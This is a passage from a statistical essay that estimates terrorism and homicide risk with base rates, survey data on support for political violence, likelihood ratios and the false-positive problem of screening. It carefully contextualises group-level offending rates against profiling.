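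Two attacks account for 88% of the deaths. The 9/11 hijackers killed 2,979 people, and the right-wing bombers of a federal building in Oklahoma City killed 168 in 1995. Which ideology looks deadliest depends on whether the count includes such attacks, and whether it should is a hard question.

| Ideology | Deaths, all attacks | Share | Deaths without the two largest | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
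| Islamist | 3,118 | 87% | 139 | 32% |
| Right-wing | 363 | 10% | 195 | 45% |
| Left-wing | 68 | 2% | 68 | 16% |
| Other or unknown | 28 | 1% | 28 | 7% |
| Total | 3,577 | | 430 | |

Without the two attacks, the annual risk of being killed falls to 1 in 33.1 million. The risk from 2023 to 2025 was higher, at 1 in 19.1 million a year, although Nowrasteh found no statistically significant rise in the number of attacks since 1975. (He sometimes calls these figures three-year risks, but 53 deaths in three years among some 340 million people gives 1 in 19 million for each year.) He also warns that a single attack could reverse the ranking of the right and the left.

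Calculating an offending rate requires the number of killers, not the number of deaths. *Individual Terrorist Motivations (2011–2025)*, a reanalysis by the blogger Kriegman, names the killers and gives the ideology Nowrasteh assigned to each. From the start of 2011 to the San Bernardino shooting in December 2015, there were 24 killers, of whom 15 were right-wing, seven Islamist and two left-wing.

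The sociologist Charles Kurzman uses a figure of about 3 million for the Muslim population of the United States in 2016. Over those 4.9 years, that is 14.7 million person-years, so

7 ÷ 14.7 million = about 1 in 2.1 million a year

The Poisson interval for the rate based on the seven Muslim killers runs from 1 in 5.2 million to 1 in a million a year. The other 17 killers came from about 313 million people, a rate of roughly 1 in 90 million a year. On these figures, an American Muslim was about 43 times as likely as another American to commit a terrorist killing.

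The estimate that Muslims are 43 times as likely as everyone else to kill for an ideology is fair to cite. Its main weakness is the small number of cases, and it also assumes that no Muslim is counted under another ideology. But even if it is right, only one Muslim in 2.1 million killed for an ideology in an average year. The relative risk is so large because terrorist killing is extremely rare among everyone else, at about one person in 90 million a year.

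The comparison also depends on which group the killers are counted against. Dividing the number of jihadist killers by the number of all Muslims is like dividing the number of neo-Nazi killers by the number of all conservatives. In polls, somewhat more than a third of American adults, or about 90 million people, call themselves conservative. With that denominator, the right-wing rate for 2011 to 2015 would be about 1 in 29 million. Most conservatives would object that they have nothing to do with neo-Nazis, and most Muslims can say the same about Islamic State.

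The years from 2011 to 2015 included the rise of Islamic State, so they might be unrepresentative, but a rough estimate for the whole period from 1975 is close to the same figure. The estimate assumes that Islamists were 32% of the 186 killers outside the two largest attacks, matching the share of deaths they caused, and that the Muslim population averaged 2 million. That gives 60 killers in 102 million person-years, or 1 in 1.7 million a year.

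Counting the 19 hijackers of 9/11, who were visitors although the population figure covers residents, raises the offending rate only to 1 in 1.3 million. Counting them also multiplies the number of people killed by Islamists by 22. A very large attack greatly changes the risk of being a victim but barely changes the offending rate, so whether to count 9/11 matters much less for judging how likely a neighbour is to commit violence than for judging one's own safety.

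### Counting plots, arrests and travel

Counting only killers is the strictest measure, while *Muslim-American Involvement with Violent Extremism, 2016* (Kurzman, 2017) uses one of the broadest. It identified 414 Muslim Americans associated with violent extremism in the 15 years after 9/11, or 27 a year. Many had nothing to do with attacks in the United States. Of the 46 people counted in 2016, 22 had travelled or tried to travel to join militant groups overseas, and 23 were associated with plots against American targets.

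*Jihadist Terrorism in the United States*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists 27 jihadist attacks and 46 foiled plots from 2013 to 2019, but only eight attacks and ten foiled plots from 2020 to January 1, 2025. It links the fall to Islamic State's loss of its territory in 2019.

The table converts these counts to offending rates. It uses a Muslim population of 3 million for every American row, which slightly overstates the recent rates because that population has grown. It also treats each CSIS incident as the work of one person.

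| Count | Who is included | People a year | Offending rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzman, 2001–2016 | anyone associated with violent extremism, including travel abroad | 27 | 1 in 110,000 |
| Kurzman, 2016 | people linked to plots against US targets | 23 | 1 in 130,000 |
| CSIS, 2013–2019 | attacks and foiled plots | 10.4 | 1 in 290,000 |
| CSIS, 2020–2024 | attacks and foiled plots | 3.6 | 1 in 830,000 |
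| Sageman, the West, 2001–2011 | plotters who took a concrete step, without stings | 21 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Kriegman, 2011–2015 | Islamists who killed somebody | 1.4 | 1 in 2.1 million |

The highest rate is about 19 times the lowest, mostly because the researchers counted different things. The rate also varies by year. *Muslim-American Involvement with Violent Extremism, 2001-2025* (Kurzman, 2026) reports a peak of 90 cases in 2015 and only seven in 2020, which would give rates of 1 in 33,000 and 1 in 430,000. The rates for attacks and plots are the most useful for the woman in Perth, who fears an attack on her family, because a man who leaves to fight in Syria may be dangerous but no longer lives near her.

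Kurzman also compared the risk of being killed by a Muslim extremist with the risk of being killed for being Muslim in 2016, the year a gunman inspired by Islamic State killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. Muslim extremists killed 54 people in a population of 324 million, or 1 in 6 million. Four people were killed for being Muslim in a Muslim population of 3 million, or 1 in 750,000, which Kurzman rounds to one in a million. Four cases are too few for a precise comparison, but even in one of the worst years for Islamist violence since 9/11, an American Muslim was probably more likely to be killed by an anti-Muslim killer than an average American was to be killed by a Muslim extremist.

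### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Islamist extremist incidents in the United States have risen again recently. The Anti-Defamation League (2026), a Jewish civil rights organization, recorded five in 2025 and another five by 8 September 2026. Most involved lone perpetrators, and the total includes cases in which people were arrested before they hurt anyone.

The Cato Institute (2025) identified 237 foreign-born terrorists, of any ideology, who killed 3,046 people on American soil from 1975 to 2024. The annual chance of being killed by one was 1 in 4.6 million. Almost all of the deaths were from 9/11. In a later Cato update, Nowrasteh counted five attacks by foreign-born terrorists in President Trump's second term, which killed eight people, the most since his first term. He put the annual risk at roughly 1 in 85 million.

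The announcement doesn't give the period behind that last figure, but it appears to cover 2025 and 2026. In a population of about 342 million, an annual risk of 1 in 85 million means about four deaths a year, so the eight deaths must be spread over two years.

A December 2025 Cato Institute article by Nowrasteh makes it possible to estimate how many of the deaths came in 2026. Three of the foreign-born killers it discusses had attacked since the start of the term. A Moldovan-born teenager had killed his two parents to finance a white supremacist revolution, an Egyptian Islamist had killed one person, and Rahmanullah Lakanwal, an Afghan, had fatally shot a National Guard member in Washington. If the update counts all three attacks, the other two attacks and four deaths would have happened in 2026. Lakanwal's motive was still uncertain, and Nowrasteh classified him as an Islamist only provisionally.

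The 1 in 85 million figure is much lower than 1 in 4.6 million mostly because it leaves out 9/11, so the difference is not evidence of a trend.

### Homicide and ethnic groups

Ordinary homicide kills about 284 times as many Americans as terrorism, so it should matter far more to anyone concerned with safety. Differences between ethnic groups are also best documented for homicide, and people most often cite the American figures for Black and white people.

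The FBI's expanded homicide tables for 2019, the last year before killings surged during the pandemic, list 16,245 offenders. Police recorded 6,425 as Black, 4,728 as white and 340 as another race. They didn't know the race of the remaining 4,752. The overall murder rate that year was about 1 in 20,000, the same as Nowrasteh's figure for 2023 to 2025, so the 2019 numbers are still a reasonable guide to the size of the risk.

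There were about 44 million Black Americans and 250 million white Americans, with most Hispanic people counted as white. Dividing the number of known offenders in each group by its population gives yearly rates of 1 in 6,800 for Black Americans and 1 in 53,000 for white Americans.

Both rates are too low because they leave out unknown offenders and because police forces sent the FBI details of only about 85% of murders. If the missing offenders resemble the known ones, the rates rise to about 1 in 4,100 and 1 in 32,000, and the relative risk stays at 7.7. This assumption may slightly understate the rate for Black Americans, since police solve a smaller share of the killings of Black victims, and most of those victims' killers are Black.

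On these figures, Black Americans are a little over 13% of the population and 56% of known killers. Applying the second number to a Black stranger confuses the share of killers who are Black with the chance that a Black person is a killer, an error called the transposed conditional. The chance that a randomly chosen Black American kills someone in a given year is 1 in 4,100. That rate covers men, women and children, and it includes a few people who killed in circumstances no stranger would encounter, such as a fight between relatives.

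### Why arrests are not offences

For crimes other than homicide, most published comparisons use arrests. Someone who is arrested may be innocent, and many offenders are never caught. Even for murder, police closed only about 61% of cases in 2019.

Arrests for ordinary crimes, like those for terrorism, depend on where the police look. The American Civil Liberties Union's *A Tale of Two Countries* (2020) found that police arrested Black Americans for possessing marijuana at 3.6 times the white rate, although the two groups use it about equally. Arrest rates are therefore a very poor measure of how much each group uses marijuana.

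Official terrorism figures can also include people who were not convicted under a terrorism law. The US Justice Department had a list of 627 "terrorism-related" convictions from 9/11 to the end of 2015. The Cato Institute found that only 280 were under a terrorism law, and only 70 were for planning or carrying out an attack on American soil. Forty of those 70 people were foreign-born. Three men on the list had bought two truckloads of stolen breakfast cereal. An informant had told the FBI that they tried to buy a grenade launcher, but agents found no evidence of it.

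Surveys of victims offer a check on arrest figures for violent crime. Allen Beck of the Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Statistics compared the two in *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (2021). Black people made up 33% of those arrested for nonfatal violent crimes and just under 30% of the offenders whom victims described. Victims can misjudge a stranger's race, and the survey misses people who won't talk to interviewers. But the two figures are close enough to suggest that biased arrests explain only a small part of the racial difference in arrests for violent crime.

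### Age, sex, place and poverty

Two groups can have different rates of violence even when similar people in both behave the same way. For example, two groups might each have a million people, with one in 2,000 young men and one in 50,000 of everyone else committing a serious assault each year. If young men are 10% of the first group and 20% of the second, 68 people in the first group and 116 in the second would commit a serious assault each year.

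| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders among young men | 50 | 100 |
| Offenders among everyone else | 18 | 16 |
| Offending rate | 1 in 14,700 | 1 in 8,600 |

The second group's rate is 1.7 times the first's, though its members are no more likely to commit violence than people of the same age and sex in the first. Statisticians adjust for this by standardizing, which means calculating what each group's rate would be if both had the same mix of ages and sexes.

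Neither sex nor age could explain the relative risk of 7.7 between Black and white Americans. Men make up 88% of killers whose sex is known, but both groups are about half male, so sex explains almost none of the difference. Age explains a little, because the median Black American is roughly a decade younger than the median non-Hispanic white American.

Family and neighbourhood circumstances can explain much of the difference in violence between ethnic groups. In *Social Anatomy of Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Violence* (2005), Robert Sampson, Jeffrey Morenoff and Stephen Raudenbush followed 2,974 young people in 180 Chicago neighbourhoods and asked them about their own violence rather than relying on arrest records. The odds of having been violent were 85% higher for Black participants than for white ones. The parents' marital status, how recently the family had immigrated, and the neighbourhood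 explained over 60% of that gap. Latino participants were 10% less violent than white ones, and the same factors explained all of that difference.

The cause of the remaining gap is disputed. A critic can point out that nearly 40% of the gap remained, and that the survey mostly covered fights and threats, where the gap is much smaller than for homicide, so factors that explain most of an 85% difference may not explain most of a sevenfold one. The critic can also question whether factors such as family structure cause violence or result from the same troubles that cause it. And if poverty were the whole explanation, poor Latino immigrants should be more violent than they are.

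Defenders of the neighbourhood explanation reply that researchers can hardly make the comparison properly. Sampson and the sociologist William Julius Wilson argued in 1995 that the worst neighbourhoods where white city-dwellers lived were considerably better off than the average Black neighbourhood. Because so few white people live in the poorest neighbourhoods, statistical comparisons of Black and white people in equally poor places rely partly on extrapolation. Measured poverty also captures only a family's current income, while the effects of segregation and lost wealth can last for generations.

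This dispute matters a great deal for policy but less for judging one person, because violence is concentrated in a small part of any group. Andrew Papachristos and colleagues found in *Tragic, but not random* (2015) that 70% of Chicago's nonfatal gunshot injuries occurred in networks of people arrested together that included less than 6% of the city's population. If killers are similarly concentrated, most Black residents of the city are far less likely to kill than the average for Black Americans suggests, and a few are far more likely.

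### From a yearly rate to one encounter

Nobody passing a stranger on the street wants to know whether he will kill somebody this year. The relevant probability is that he will attack during the encounter, which is much lower. It can be estimated from the yearly rate:

chance per encounter = offending rate × share of killings with a stranger as the victim ÷ encounters with strangers per person per year

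The offending rate comes from the homicide figures above. The other two numbers need assumptions.

In the FBI's 2019 tables, the killer was a stranger to the victim in about 10% of murders and a relative or acquaintance in about 41%. The relationship was unknown in the remaining half. If the unknown cases resemble the known ones, strangers committed about 20% of murders. If every unknown killer was a stranger, the share would be nearly 60%. The calculation uses 20% and assumes it is the same for every group.

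There are no official figures for encounters between strangers. If an average person comes close enough to 20 strangers a day for one to attack the other, on pavements, in shops and on buses, that makes 7,300 encounters a year. People in cities have many more, and people in remote places have fewer.

For a Black American chosen at random, the result is

(1 ÷ 4,100) × 0.2 ÷ 7,300 = about 1 in 150 million

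For a white American, the chance per encounter is about 1 in 1.2 billion. The relative risk is still 7.7, because every step multiplied both rates by the same numbers, but the absolute difference is about six in a billion per encounter. The danger remains small even under assumptions that make it as large as is plausible. With a stranger share of 60% and only five encounters a day, the chance for a Black stranger is 1 in 12 million.

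The same method gives a much higher figure for less serious violence. The Justice Department's survey of victims found about 21 violent crimes per 1,000 people aged 12 or over in 2019, mostly simple assaults, without a weapon or serious injury. If strangers committed two in five of these crimes, the average chance of becoming a victim in a single encounter is about 1 in 870,000. That is more than 800 times the average chance of being killed, which is one reason worrying about a punch or a robbery makes more sense than worrying about murder.

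Sageman's rate of 1 in 1.1 million a year, spread over 7,300 encounters, gives about one chance in 8 billion that a Muslim stranger is about to carry out a terrorist attack at any given meeting. For the man next door in Perth, the yearly rate is the better starting point, because her son might play in his yard every week for years. Over ten more years, it adds up to a 1 in 110,000 chance that he is involved in a plot of any kind against anyone.

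All these estimates average the danger over encounters, but the danger varies. A killing is far more likely outside a bar at two in the morning than in a library at noon, and more likely from a man shouting threats than from one reading a newspaper. Most encounters are therefore even safer than the average, while a few are much more dangerous. A stranger's behaviour is usually a far better guide to the danger than his religion or skin colour.

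## What an extreme belief or a warning sign adds

Suppose the neighbour in Perth remarks that killing civilians is often justified in defence of Islam. Most Muslims don't believe this, so the woman should raise her estimate of the danger he poses. The size of the increase depends on the remark's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often future attackers say such things than harmless people do.

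### Opinion and action

Sageman complains that people use the word "radicalization" for both acquiring extreme ideas and turning to violence. Anyone who confuses the two will assume that people who praise violence are about to commit it. In the ten years after 9/11, he writes, thousands of young people boasted of being holy warriors, especially on the internet, and very few of them took any step towards an attack.

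*The Stagnation in Terrorism Research* (Sageman, 2014) describes the two-step model that American intelligence analysts adopted after seeing that many people talk but few act. A person first joins a political protest community, whose members share grievances and a vocabulary. Later, a few members turn to violence, often because they think the community achieves nothing. The analysts hoped to identify these few by distinctive words or behaviour. Sageman, who had worked in the intelligence community for eight years, knew of no agreed list of such signs and no test of how often harmless people show them.

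The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko separated opinion from action more sharply in a 2017 article in *American Psychologist*, which describes two pyramids. The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about a cause, through people who sympathise with it and people who think it justifies violence, to people who feel personally obliged to commit violence. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law, to terrorists who attack civilians. Somebody can spend a lifetime near the top of the opinion pyramid and at the bottom of the action pyramid. McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that about 99% of people with radical opinions never act on them. Other people join in violence without having held radical opinions, perhaps because a brother asked them to or because they wanted revenge for a personal wrong.

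The opinions may still be harmful. Most smokers never get lung cancer, but smoking causes most lung cancer. In the same way, an ideology could cause most of a country's terrorism even if only one believer in 100,000 ever attacked anybody. Sageman is sceptical of explanations that start from ideology, but he has no doubt that it is an important part of why people turn to violence. So a government may have good reason to argue against an ideology whose believers are nearly all peaceful. The woman in Perth, however, needs to know how many of the believers attack.

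### How many people say they support violence

By 2021, American surveys had put public support for political violence at between 8% and 40%. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, suspected that careless answers explained much of it. One widely used question asked how far violence by the respondent's own party was justified, with five possible answers from "not at all" to "a great deal". Researchers counted every answer except "not at all" as support, so someone who answered at random had a four in five chance of being counted as a supporter. If nobody supported violence but 31% of people answered at random, the survey would still show support of about 25% (0.31 × 0.8).

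Researchers ran four experiments in 2021 with about 4,900 Democrats and Republicans. In one, participants read a news story, adapted from a real event, about a driver who hit political opponents with his car. In two others, participants read an invented story about a political murder in Iowa. The researchers then asked which state the story was set in and classed anyone who got it wrong as disengaged. About 31% failed this check in the car experiment and 19% in the murder experiments.

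| Story | Attentive people who called the attack justified | Disengaged people who called it justified |
|---|---|---|
| Car attack | 12% | 38% |
| Murder | 4% | 34% |
| Murder, repeated with another survey company | 6% | 28% |

Among attentive people, the figure fell to about 3% when they were asked whether they supported what the killer had done, and at least 97% of them wanted him charged. In the car experiment, the political motive made almost no difference. About 21% of all respondents called the attack justified whether or not the politics were included, which suggests that some people tolerate violence in general.

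In the fourth experiment, people chose a sentence for a man convicted of a crime against a political opponent. The crime ranged from protesting without a permit to murder. Nearly half chose the lightest sentence, community service, for the non-violent crimes, but only 2.6% of attentive participants chose it for murder. Across the experiments, the median estimate of support for partisan violence was 2.9%, compared with 18.5% in the earlier surveys.

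Kalmoe and Mason, the political scientists who had popularised the five-answer question, objected in *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence* that their own book had already shown how much the answers depend on wording. Across the book's questions, the share of violent answers ranged from 1% who said they had been physically aggressive in politics to 80% who approved of the violence of the American Revolution. They also had a good point about the attention check. Aggressive people are more likely both to miss a small detail in a story and to endorse violence, so discarding everyone who forgot the state may discard sincere supporters of violence. The Westwood paper's own appendix had mislabelled the states.

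Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues, in *Reply to Kalmoe and Mason*, answered that they hadn't relied on discarding anybody, since they had also calculated limits for the whole sample. Assuming that at most 20% of the disengaged people truly supported the murder, support in the whole population would be at most 6.86%. Without any assumption, the limit rises to 25%. They added that a separate team had found the same bias with a different attention check. They also noted that when Kalmoe and Mason asked people what violence they'd had in mind, some described property crime and some weren't thinking of violence at all.

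Westwood's team probably has the better of this, at least for murder. More recent surveys show the same pattern, with support falling as the question becomes more specific:

- IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025) describes a survey by Ryan Kennedy of Ohio State University, who had an AI interviewer ask people to explain their answers. Most of those who had said that violence or force could be justified had misread the question, for example by taking "force" to mean legal pressure. The conversation may also have changed some people's minds, so it isn't a pure measure of what they thought beforehand.
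- Support for murdering a political opponent was about 3% in the weeks before the activist Charlie Kirk's assassination in September 2025 and about 1% in the weeks after, according to Good Authority's *Very few Americans support actual political violence. Many more support intimidation* (2025). In another study it describes, nearly 20% approved of posting online the location of the politician they thought was doing the most harm.
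- In a survey by the polling organisation PRRI (2026), 5% endorsed killing a political opponent who poses a clear danger to the country. On a vaguer question, whether "true American patriots" may have to resort to violence, 20% agreed. Republican agreement had fallen from 29% before Donald Trump's re-election to 19%, as PRRI reports, so the answer seems to depend partly on who is in power.

The largest of these recent surveys found both the highest figure and one of the lowest. For *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*, Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 8,248 adults in May and June 2025. They defined force or violence as physical force strong enough to cause pain or injury. When asked a general question, 2.5% said that violence for an important political objective was usually or always justified. But 35.6% said so for at least one of 20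 specific objectives, such as stopping illegal immigration (14.3%), stopping police violence (13.2%) and protecting the rights of animals (11.9%).

Each person had 20 chances to count as a supporter, one for each question. If everybody had an independent 2% chance of ticking the wrong box on each question, a third of them would do so at least once. Some people may also have been thinking of lawful force by police or border guards. When asked about their own behaviour, 1.8% of respondents said they were very or completely willing to kill somebody for a political goal. *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, which uses the 2022 round of the same survey, likewise found that most people who endorsed violence were unwilling to commit it themselves. Dolan (2026), in *Support for political violence drops across the board*, reports a newer survey in which support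 fell before the 2026 midterm elections.

### The likelihood ratio of an extreme opinion

Even if only 1.8% of American adults say they're willing to kill, that is about 4.8 million people. Nowrasteh lists 208 politically motivated killers over 51 years, or about four a year. If all four came from the 4.8 million, one in 1.2 million of them would kill in a given year. Counting non-lethal attacks raises the rate, but not by enough to make stated willingness to kill a good predictor. Westwood and colleagues cite 48 incidents of political violence in the United States in 2019, which would be one for every 100,000 of those people.

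The same reasoning limits the likelihood ratio of any opinion. The share of attackers who hold it can't exceed 100%, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the opinion's share of the population. An opinion that a fifth of the country holds can multiply the odds that someone is an attacker by five at most.

| Answer | Share of adults | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Highest possible rate of political killing |
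|---|---|---|---|
| Violence usually or always justified for at least one of 20 aims | 35.6% | 2.8 | 1 in 24 million a year |
| Patriots may have to resort to violence | 20% | 5 | 1 in 13 million a year |
| Killing a dangerous political opponent is acceptable | 5% | 20 | 1 in 3.3 million a year |
| Very or completely willing to kill for a political aim | 1.8% | 56 | 1 in 1.2 million a year |

An actual estimate, rather than a limit, needs data on attackers. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 terrorists who acted alone or nearly alone. In 79% of cases, other people had known about the attacker's commitment to an extremist ideology. The closest survey for the share of harmless people who hold extreme beliefs is the Pew Research Center's 2017 survey of American Muslims. About 5% said that killing civilians for a political, social or religious cause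 was often justified, and another 7% said it sometimes was. Among the American public as a whole, the two answers totaled about 14%, slightly more than among Muslims.

Dividing 0.79 by 0.05 gives a likelihood ratio of about 16. Sageman's count of plots implied that about 1 in 1.1 million Western Muslims a year was involved in one, so

(1 ÷ 1.1 million) × 16 = about 1 in 70,000 a year

for a Muslim who says that killing civilians is often justified. The two measures don't match exactly, because being known for an ideology isn't the same as ticking a box in a survey. The 5% is the weaker number. If three of those five percentage points came from careless or confused answers, only 2% sincerely hold the opinion, the likelihood ratio is about 40, and the rate is 1 in 28,000. Inflated surveys therefore make an extreme opinion look both more common and less informative than it is. A man who volunteers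 the opinion to a neighbour has probably thought about it more than somebody filling in a form, so the higher rate may suit the woman in Perth better.

That is a large increase on 1 in 1.1 million, but the chance that he will take no part in a plot that year is still more than 99.99%. She might reasonably avoid a man who talks like that for reasons unrelated to his chance of being a terrorist.

Careless answers distort other supposed signs too, sometimes in the opposite direction. In the older surveys, the most aggressive people were 82 percentage points more likely than the least aggressive to support political violence. Westwood and colleagues found that the difference fell to 20 points when they counted only attentive respondents and asked about a specific crime. People who tick boxes at random tend to score high on both aggression and support for violence, which makes the two look linked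 even when they aren't.

### A sign that is right 99% of the time

Opinions are weak signs, so consider a very good one. Imagine a test that correctly flags 99% of the people who will commit an attack this year and correctly clears 99% of the people who won't. If one person in a million is an attacker, a country of 100 million has 100 attackers, and the results look like this:

| | Attackers | Harmless people |
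|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 999,999 |
| Cleared | 1 | 98,999,901 |

Only 99 of the 1,000,098 people flagged are attackers, or about 1 in 10,000. The other 999,999 are false positives, harmless people whom the test flagged. Bayes's rule gives the same answer, since the likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99, and multiplying odds of one to a million by 99 gives about 1 to 10,000. Concluding from the test's 99% accuracy that a flagged person is 99% likely to be an attacker is a mistake called the transposed conditional.

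Sageman made this argument with real numbers in a 2017 book. The Intercept's *Misunderstanding Terrorism* quotes his example, in which Western police apply a profile to all 25 million Muslims in the West. The profile catches all 22 terrorists who emerge in an average year and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The police would jail 250,000 innocent people along with the 22, or more than 11,000 for each terrorist.

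Sageman (2021), in *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate*, concluded that most of the people whom imperfect indicators pick out will be open sympathisers who would never have become violent. Pursuing them takes officers away from real threats and exposes the sympathisers to harassment and sometimes prosecution. He argues that scholars who help to write the indicators have a moral duty to explain this to the officials who use them.

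The psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen had made the general point in 1955, in *Antecedent Probability and the Efficiency of Psychometric Signs, Patterns, or Cutting Scores*. Their best-known example was a questionnaire meant to identify army recruits who would adjust badly to military life. It flagged 55% of the men who did badly and 19% of those who did well. If 5% of recruits do badly, 10,000 recruits include 500 such men, and the questionnaire flags 275 of them. It also flags 1,805 of the other 9,500, so only 13% of the flagged men would do badly. An officer who predicted that every recruit would do well would be right 95% of the time, compared with 80% for one who followed the questionnaire.

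Meehl and Rosen also gave the condition for a flagged person to be more likely dangerous than not:

base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) > false positive rate ÷ true positive rate

If one person in a million is an attacker and a test catches 99% of attackers, a person it flags is more likely than not to be an attacker only if the test wrongly flags fewer than about one in a million harmless people. No known test for future violence comes anywhere near that accuracy.

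Combining signs helps in principle. Two independent signs with a likelihood ratio of 99 each would raise the chance from one in a million to about 1%, and three would raise it to about 49%. But signs of extremism are rarely independent. A man who shares an extremist preacher's videos probably also follows the preacher's account and has friends who follow it, so an investigator learns little more from seeing all three signs than from seeing one.

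#### Whether such a sign is useless

In *Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier used base-rate arithmetic to dismiss FAST, an American programme to detect people who intend to commit a crime. He said the arithmetic makes tests for rare events like airplane terrorism "useless". That goes too far, because the imaginary 99% test cuts the number of people worth a second look from 100 million to one million and misses only one attacker in 100. Whether the test is worth using depends on what the second look involves.

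The Cato Institute compares screening for terrorists with screening for prostate cancer. Many men who test positive don't have the cancer, or have a form too mild ever to harm them, much as most sympathisers would never harm anybody. Screening can still make sense if a positive result leads to a repeat blood test, but much less so if it always leads to surgery. Similarly, checking a flagged name against a list of recent explosives purchases does almost no harm to an innocent person, while questioning him at work may get him fired.

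The disagreement matters most in sting operations. Sageman argues that when FBI agents choose targets by non-specific signs, those men would probably never have turned to violence without the agents. This follows from the low base rate of violence if the agents rely only on such signs. A prosecutor could reply that pressing the button on what a man believes is a real bomb is much stronger evidence than any opinion he holds. How much stronger depends on how many otherwise harmless young men would press it after months of encouragement from an older, impressive friend, and nobody has measured that.

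### Released offenders

The tools that courts and psychiatric hospitals use to predict violence are far less accurate than the imaginary 99% test, but they are more useful in practice because they are used on people among whom violence is common. In a 2012 article in the *BMJ*, Seena Fazel and colleagues combined 73 samples with almost 25,000 people, mostly prisoners and psychiatric patients. Nearly 24% went on to offend over an average of about four years. Among people the tools had rated as moderate or high risk, a median of 41% committed a violent offence, compared with 9% of those rated as low risk.

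The tools caught 92% of the people who became violent, but they also flagged 64% of those who didn't. Their likelihood ratio was therefore only 1.4 (0.92 ÷ 0.64), which would raise a base rate of one in a million to about 1 in 700,000. Among released offenders, a 41% chance of violence is high enough to justify closer supervision, though most of the people flagged still committed no violence. Fazel's team concluded that the evidence didn't support using the tools alone to decide on detention, sentencing or release. If the 99% test existed, 97% of the people it flagged in a group where 24% offend would be offenders.

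Newer evidence about the tools is no more encouraging. In 2022 Fazel and other colleagues reviewed 36 studies, covering nearly 600,000 people, of 11 tools that judges use at sentencing. The usual measure of accuracy is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen reoffender than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't reoffend, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect. In the larger independent studies, the tools scored between 0.57 and 0.75. Smaller studies, and those that the tools' developers helped write, tended to report better results.

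A previous conviction for terrorism also raises the base rate greatly, though less than most people expect. The researcher Thomas Renard followed several hundred people convicted of jihadist offences in Belgium and found that fewer than 5% returned to terrorism. Even a rate of 2% would be more than 20,000 times the yearly rate for Western Muslims as a whole. The comparison is rough because the Belgian figure covers many years, but convicted terrorists clearly belong in a different reference class from ordinary members of their religion.

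### People whom MI5 was watching

In October 2017 Andrew Parker, the director general of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, said that it was investigating about 3,000 people involved in extremist activity and had looked at more than 20,000 others in the past. That year was Britain's worst for terrorism in over a decade, and six men carried out Islamist attacks, at Westminster, Manchester Arena, London Bridge and Parsons Green.

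David Anderson, a lawyer whom the government asked to review the first three of these attacks, reported that one attacker, Khuram Butt, was under active investigation. Two others, Khalid Masood and Salman Abedi, were among the people whose cases MI5 had closed. The other three men were on neither list. Britain had about 3.4 million Muslims, which gives these rates for the year:

| Group | Attackers | People | Rate |
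|---|---|---|---|
| All British Muslims | 6 | 3.4 million | 1 in 570,000 |
| Closed cases | 2 | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Active investigations | 1 | 3,000 | 1 in 3,000 |

People under active investigation by MI5 were therefore about 190 times as likely as British Muslims in general to carry out an attack that year, and people whose cases were closed were about 57 times as likely. These figures are rough, because some of the people on the lists weren't Muslims and one or two attackers are too few for a precise rate. MI5's judgment was informative, but for each person under active investigation who carried out an attack that year, 2,999 did not.

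These figures make the people under watch look less dangerous than they were, because MI5 and the police arrested some of them in time. In December 2017 Parker told ministers that the security services had stopped nine attacks in the past year. If each of those plots involved two people under active investigation, 19 of the 3,000 attacked or meant to, which is about 1 in 160. That is well above any rate that selecting people by opinion alone could produce, but too low to make following everyone practical. Watching one suspect around the clock can take two dozen officers, so watching 3,000 would take about 72,000, and MI5 had a staff of roughly 4,000.

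Closing a case is also a judgment about probability, and a reasonable one can turn out badly. After the Bondi attack, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that Australia's security service had examined one of the two alleged gunmen for six months starting in 2019 because of his associates, and had found no sign of an ongoing threat. If Australia's closed cases are anything like Britain's in 2017, thousands of other people with similar files have not attacked anyone.

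### Threats with preparation behind them

Low base rates are sometimes taken as a reason to ignore warnings, but a strong enough sign can overwhelm any base rate. In the invented country of 100 million people, four people a year carry out a deadly attack alone. Suppose that before attacking, two of the four tell a friend that they are going to do it, name the place and buy a weapon for it. Suppose that 20 harmless people a year do all of that as well, some of them fantasists and others people who change their minds. The likelihood ratio is

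(2 ÷ 4) ÷ (20 ÷ 100 million) = 2.5 million

The starting odds that a randomly chosen resident is an attacker are 1 to 25 million, so the odds for somebody who does all three things are 1 to 10. Counting gives the same result, since two of the 22 people who do all three are attackers. If there were 200 harmless people instead of 20, the chance would still be about 1%, or 250,000 times the base rate, and it would be an easy decision for the police to visit each of them.

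Both numbers for harmless people are guesses, because nobody keeps a record of threats that come to nothing. The number for attackers has better support, because Gill and colleagues found that in 64% of their cases, the attacker had told family or friends that he intended to take part in terrorism. Telling friends about a plan also seems to be a stronger warning sign than threatening the target. In a study for the US Secret Service, Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil examined 83 people who had attacked prominent Americans or approached them intending to. Fewer than one in ten had first sent a direct threat to the target or the police, but most had told somebody else about their interest in an attack.

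How strongly a warning indicates a real threat also depends on who gives it. Sageman notes that wives in custody disputes occasionally accuse their husbands of terrorism, while parents very rarely go out of their way to report their own children. The two reports may be worded identically, but the parents' report has a much higher likelihood ratio because so few parents of harmless sons would make it. In November 2009 a Nigerian banker told officials at the American embassy in Abuja that he feared his son had fallen in with extremists. On Christmas Day the son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit with a bomb in his underwear. Sageman blames the failure to follow up such reports on the number of false leads that analysts have to process, many of which the intelligence agencies generated themselves.

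## Whether past averages can be trusted for rare, large attacks

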